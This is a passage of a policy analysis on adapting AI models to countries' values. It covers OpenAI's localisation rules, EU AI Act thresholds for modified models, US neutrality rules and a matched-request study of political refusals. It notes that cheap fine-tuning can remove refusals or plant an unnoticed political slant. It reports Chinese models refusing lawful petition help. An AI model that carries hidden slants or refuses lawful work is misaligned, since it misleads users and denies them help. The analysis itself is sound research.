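A country can also ask a closed developer to adapt a model. OpenAI has offered governments customised versions of ChatGPT since it launched its "OpenAI for Countries" programme (OpenAI, 2025), which it presented as an alternative to authoritarian uses of AI. It published the rules for this work in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (OpenAI, February 2026).

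A local version of an OpenAI model may use the local language and accent, respect local law and reflect cultural norms. OpenAI won't allow anyone, including governments, to use its models to enable mass surveillance, persecution, terrorism or other severe harms, or to manipulate people or erode their participation in civic life.

Stricter rules apply to OpenAI's own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. Localisation may change their language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. If the law requires OpenAI to leave something out, it has to tell the user in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why. OpenAI also promises to label anything it adds.

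OpenAI's pilot of a ChatGPT for students in Estonia, which follows the local curriculum and teaching methods, is uncontroversial. A version for the United Arab Emirates is a harder case. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* (2026), relaying Semafor's reporting, describes a project with the Abu Dhabi company G42 to fine-tune ChatGPT for the local dialect and restrict its content in line with Emirati law. One person involved said a key goal was to "project a political line consistent with the monarchy's". OpenAI plans to keep the global version available in the country and to tell users when a request runs into a legal limit.

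A political line is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's rule against changing the balance of facts. OpenAI made that promise for products it offers directly to consumers, so it may not apply if G42, rather than OpenAI, runs the Emirati version. An anonymous source disclosed the project, and the finished product may differ from what the source described.

A developer that keeps the weights can enforce such rules, for example by adding the notice about missing content to each answer or by ending a contract. The country depends on the developer's judgement and can't inspect the weights or keep using a version that the developer withdraws. A ministry that runs its own copy of an open-weight model can inspect it, keep using the same version or change it without permission, and can delete any notice that the developer wanted users to see. It also has to maintain the model. Singh and Sengupta (2025),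 in *Sovereign AI*, warn that a model's behaviour can drift from its original purpose through repeated updates if nobody monitors them.

### Who answers for a modified model

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually the company that developed it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when someone who modifies the model also becomes a provider, which the Act doesn't specify.

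The European Commission (2025) treats someone who modifies a model as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing that was, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model counts as a systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't.

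For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, a third of the original computing would cover training on another 5 trillion tokens and cost about $360,000 at the earlier prices. Continued training on 10 billion tokens uses one five-hundredth as much computing. Fine-tuning on 100 examples, which is enough to remove refusals or shift a model's politics, uses one twenty-millionth as much.

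The threshold therefore does not cover any cheap change to a model's values, and the European Commission seems to accept this. Its *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a way to spare most people who fine-tune models from providers' duties. Those duties would otherwise fall on every hospital or school that trained a model on its own documents.

The underlying test could in principle catch more, because removing a very capable model's refusals plausibly changes its systemic risk, however little computing it takes. Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), who are compliance professionals, point out in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* that the threshold may miss modifications that take little computing but greatly affect risk. They cite *The regulation of fine-tuning*, in which Hacker and Holweg would treat fine-tuning, and jailbreaking by altering a model's parameters, as substantial modifications.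 The guidelines don't bind the courts, so the question remains open. Changing a model's political slant is less likely to count under either test, because it leaves the model just as general and capable.

A modifier who becomes a provider still has few duties that concern values. They must document the modification, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the new training data. If the original model posed a systemic risk, they must also evaluate and reduce the new model's risks. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

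The Commission makes those who heavily modify one of the most capable models responsible partly because the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such large changes will affect systemic risk. But any developer can foresee that somebody will remove an open-weight model's refusals by fine-tuning it on a few examples. It would be consistent with the Commission's reasoning to expect the original developer to include that in its own risk assessment.

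These duties don't apply to hosting platforms. In the European Commission's example, a developer who uploads a model to someone else's repository is the provider. Someone who uploads a cheaply altered copy probably isn't a provider either, because the change falls below the threshold. As a result, there may be no one with a provider's duties for the alteration itself.

Platforms can label or remove a model under their own rules, but they can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Thousands of models on Hugging Face are tagged as having lost their safeguards, but uploaders add these tags themselves, and someone hiding a political slant has no reason to disclose it in a tag.

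Developers can't easily use licences to fill the gap. Those who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the paperwork, unless the model poses a systemic risk. To qualify, the licence must allow any use and can only set conditions on attribution and on sharing the model under similar terms. A developer who bans using its model for propaganda would therefore lose the exemption.

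### Rules on political content

The United States regulates political slant directly, but only in models that the federal government buys. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office (OMB), carries out the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It directs agencies to require in their contracts that models be truthful and ideologically neutral. Neutrality means that developers don't intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

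This definition allows a disclosed slant and doesn't clearly cover an accidental one, such as if a vendor trained a model on dry economics answers and unknowingly shifted its views on criminal justice to the right.

American agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its training, user guides and a way to report biased answers. They may also ask about details such as fine-tuning by a company other than the original developer, the results of bias tests and any changes made to comply with a foreign government's rules. A firm that keeps each country's changes in a separate add-on can easily answer the question about foreign rules, but one that has merged its Thai and American changes into a single model would have to explain the Thai ones to an American agency.

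The memo exempts national security systems. It also exempts models that an agency gets under a free, open-source licence, although OMB tells agencies to check these models before using them. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

China regulates content far more broadly. Under rules from 2023, companies that offer generative AI services must restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability, as Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, summarise them. To see which requests models refuse, the researchers wrote requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, such as organising a petition. They set each one in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented place, changing only the names.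 These are the shares that the models refused in English:

| Models | Set in China | Set abroad | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

A generally cautious model would refuse all three versions about equally often. The Chinese models also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the cause supported the government (53.7% versus 23.6%). Earlier research similarly found that censorship on Chinese social media targeted collective action more than criticism. The experiment can't show that the 2023 rules caused the pattern, and American models showed weaker versions of both effects.

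A firm that wants to adapt a Chinese model needs to know whether this behaviour comes from the weights or from filters on the developer's servers. Liu and colleagues counted blocks by a platform's filter as refusals, so the 86.1% refusal rate may be lower for a downloaded copy. But filters can't explain all the refusals, since the downloadable 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 also evaded such topics. The refusal rate for foreign settings was 24%, so a trade union in Canada could find that its assistant won't help with a petition.

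The models also deflected requests more often in Chinese than in English (23% of answers compared with 2%), for example by pointing the user to official channels. An audit that counted only outright refusals would have greatly overstated how helpful the models were in Chinese.

### Who should choose the values

The best argument for cheap adaptation is that every model already has values, and for most of the world, people in another country chose them. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) argue that a national model without deliberately chosen values will at best inherit those of the leading AI companies, which design their models for use everywhere and so aren't fully accountable anywhere. If changing a model's values costs only a few dollars, a minority-language community can afford it as easily as a ministry can.

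A government that wants to silence its critics can also afford a customised model, as can a company that wants its assistant to favour its own products. Users are unlikely to notice. Liu and colleagues observe that researchers can find and count deleted posts, but only the person who asked sees a model's refusal. A slight slant in a fluent answer is even harder to spot, and the firm responsible may not know about it either.

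Both uses rely on the same tools, so rules about tools can't separate them. A better test is whether the people affected know about the change, had a say in it and can easily use another version. The reported plan for the Emirates does fairly well on the last of these, since the global ChatGPT would remain available, but there are no reports that the public had a say in the political line.

Beltoft and colleagues propose that citizens help develop a written constitution for a national model, with Denmark as their example. Citizens would suggest and challenge provisions, and a committee of citizens and developers would decide on them. The researchers say each provision should list its source, who wrote it and for whom, and be in a separate section that others can revise or reuse.

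The constitution's most original feature is how it handles disagreement, by classing each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. A provision is settled if deliberation produces agreement. It is contested if a lasting disagreement about values divides social groups, and the constitution then records the minority's wording next to the majority's. It is underdetermined if the constitution deliberately leaves the matter open, for instance because the laws of two countries conflict. On a contested point, a model could describe the range of views, follow the majority by default, leave the decision to a person, or use the minority's wording in some settings. Separate add-ons would suit the last option well. Handling disagreement this way would avoid the flattening of views that training on survey data can cause.

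The researchers simulated 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, half of them developers, to test whether hostile citizens could take over the process. As long as no more than 55% of citizens pushed harmful provisions, the constitution stayed at least 90% free of them in 95% of runs. The process withstood attempts to flood the committee with false claims of disagreement until more than 80% of citizens took part.

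This robustness comes mostly from an assumption that every developer is honest. In the simulation, an honest member votes for a harmful provision 15% of the time and a hostile one 95% of the time. With h hostile members, the expected number of votes for it is

0.15 × (50 − h) + 0.95 × h = 7.5 + 0.8h

A provision needs 25 votes, so harmful provisions pass about half the time once 22 members are hostile. If all 25 developers are honest, nearly nine in ten of the citizens on the committee would have to be hostile to reach that point. If all 25 developers are hostile and every citizen is honest, the expected total is 27.5 votes, and most harmful provisions pass. Yet many people fear that a developer or a government will have too much power over a model's values.

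The committee also fell behind. Even with no hostile citizens, an average run ended with 465 items still waiting and only 77% of the harmless proposals in the constitution. Nobody has yet trained a model on a constitution written this way. Even so, the proposal is more open to outsiders than the process behind Snowdon's constitution.

### Checks before release

The experiments on refusals, politics and culture each exposed failures that an ordinary test of a model's abilities would miss. They support the following checks for anyone adapting an open-weight model:

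1. Test the version that users will actually get, with its system prompt, add-ons and compression in place. Compare it with the original model and with the original plus a good prompt.
2. Send harmful requests, and innocent ones that sound alarming, in every language the service supports. Do this even if the training data were harmless. Report each language separately. With 100 questions per language, there is a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a fault that affects 3% of answers.
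3. Ask matched political questions about the client's country, another country and an invented one. Include requests for practical help with lawful activities, and count deflections and stock answers as well as refusals.
4. Look for changed opinions on subjects outside the training data, using both everyday questions and questions in the style of the training examples. Don't rely on a few-shot preview alone. Training a second add-on on balanced answers shows how much of the change comes from fine-tuning itself.
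5. Compare the spread of answers with the spread of opinion in the country, and check the groups the model matches worst. Include neighbouring countries and other clients if they share the same weights.
6. Test skills and languages that the training didn't touch, and check whether the model still corrects a user's false assumptions, which Snowdon Large did much less reliably than Qwen.
7. Have people from the country read ordinary answers without knowing which version wrote them, rather than relying on survey scores.
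8. Keep the original weights and the training data, and tell users what changed, who asked for it and how to reach another version.
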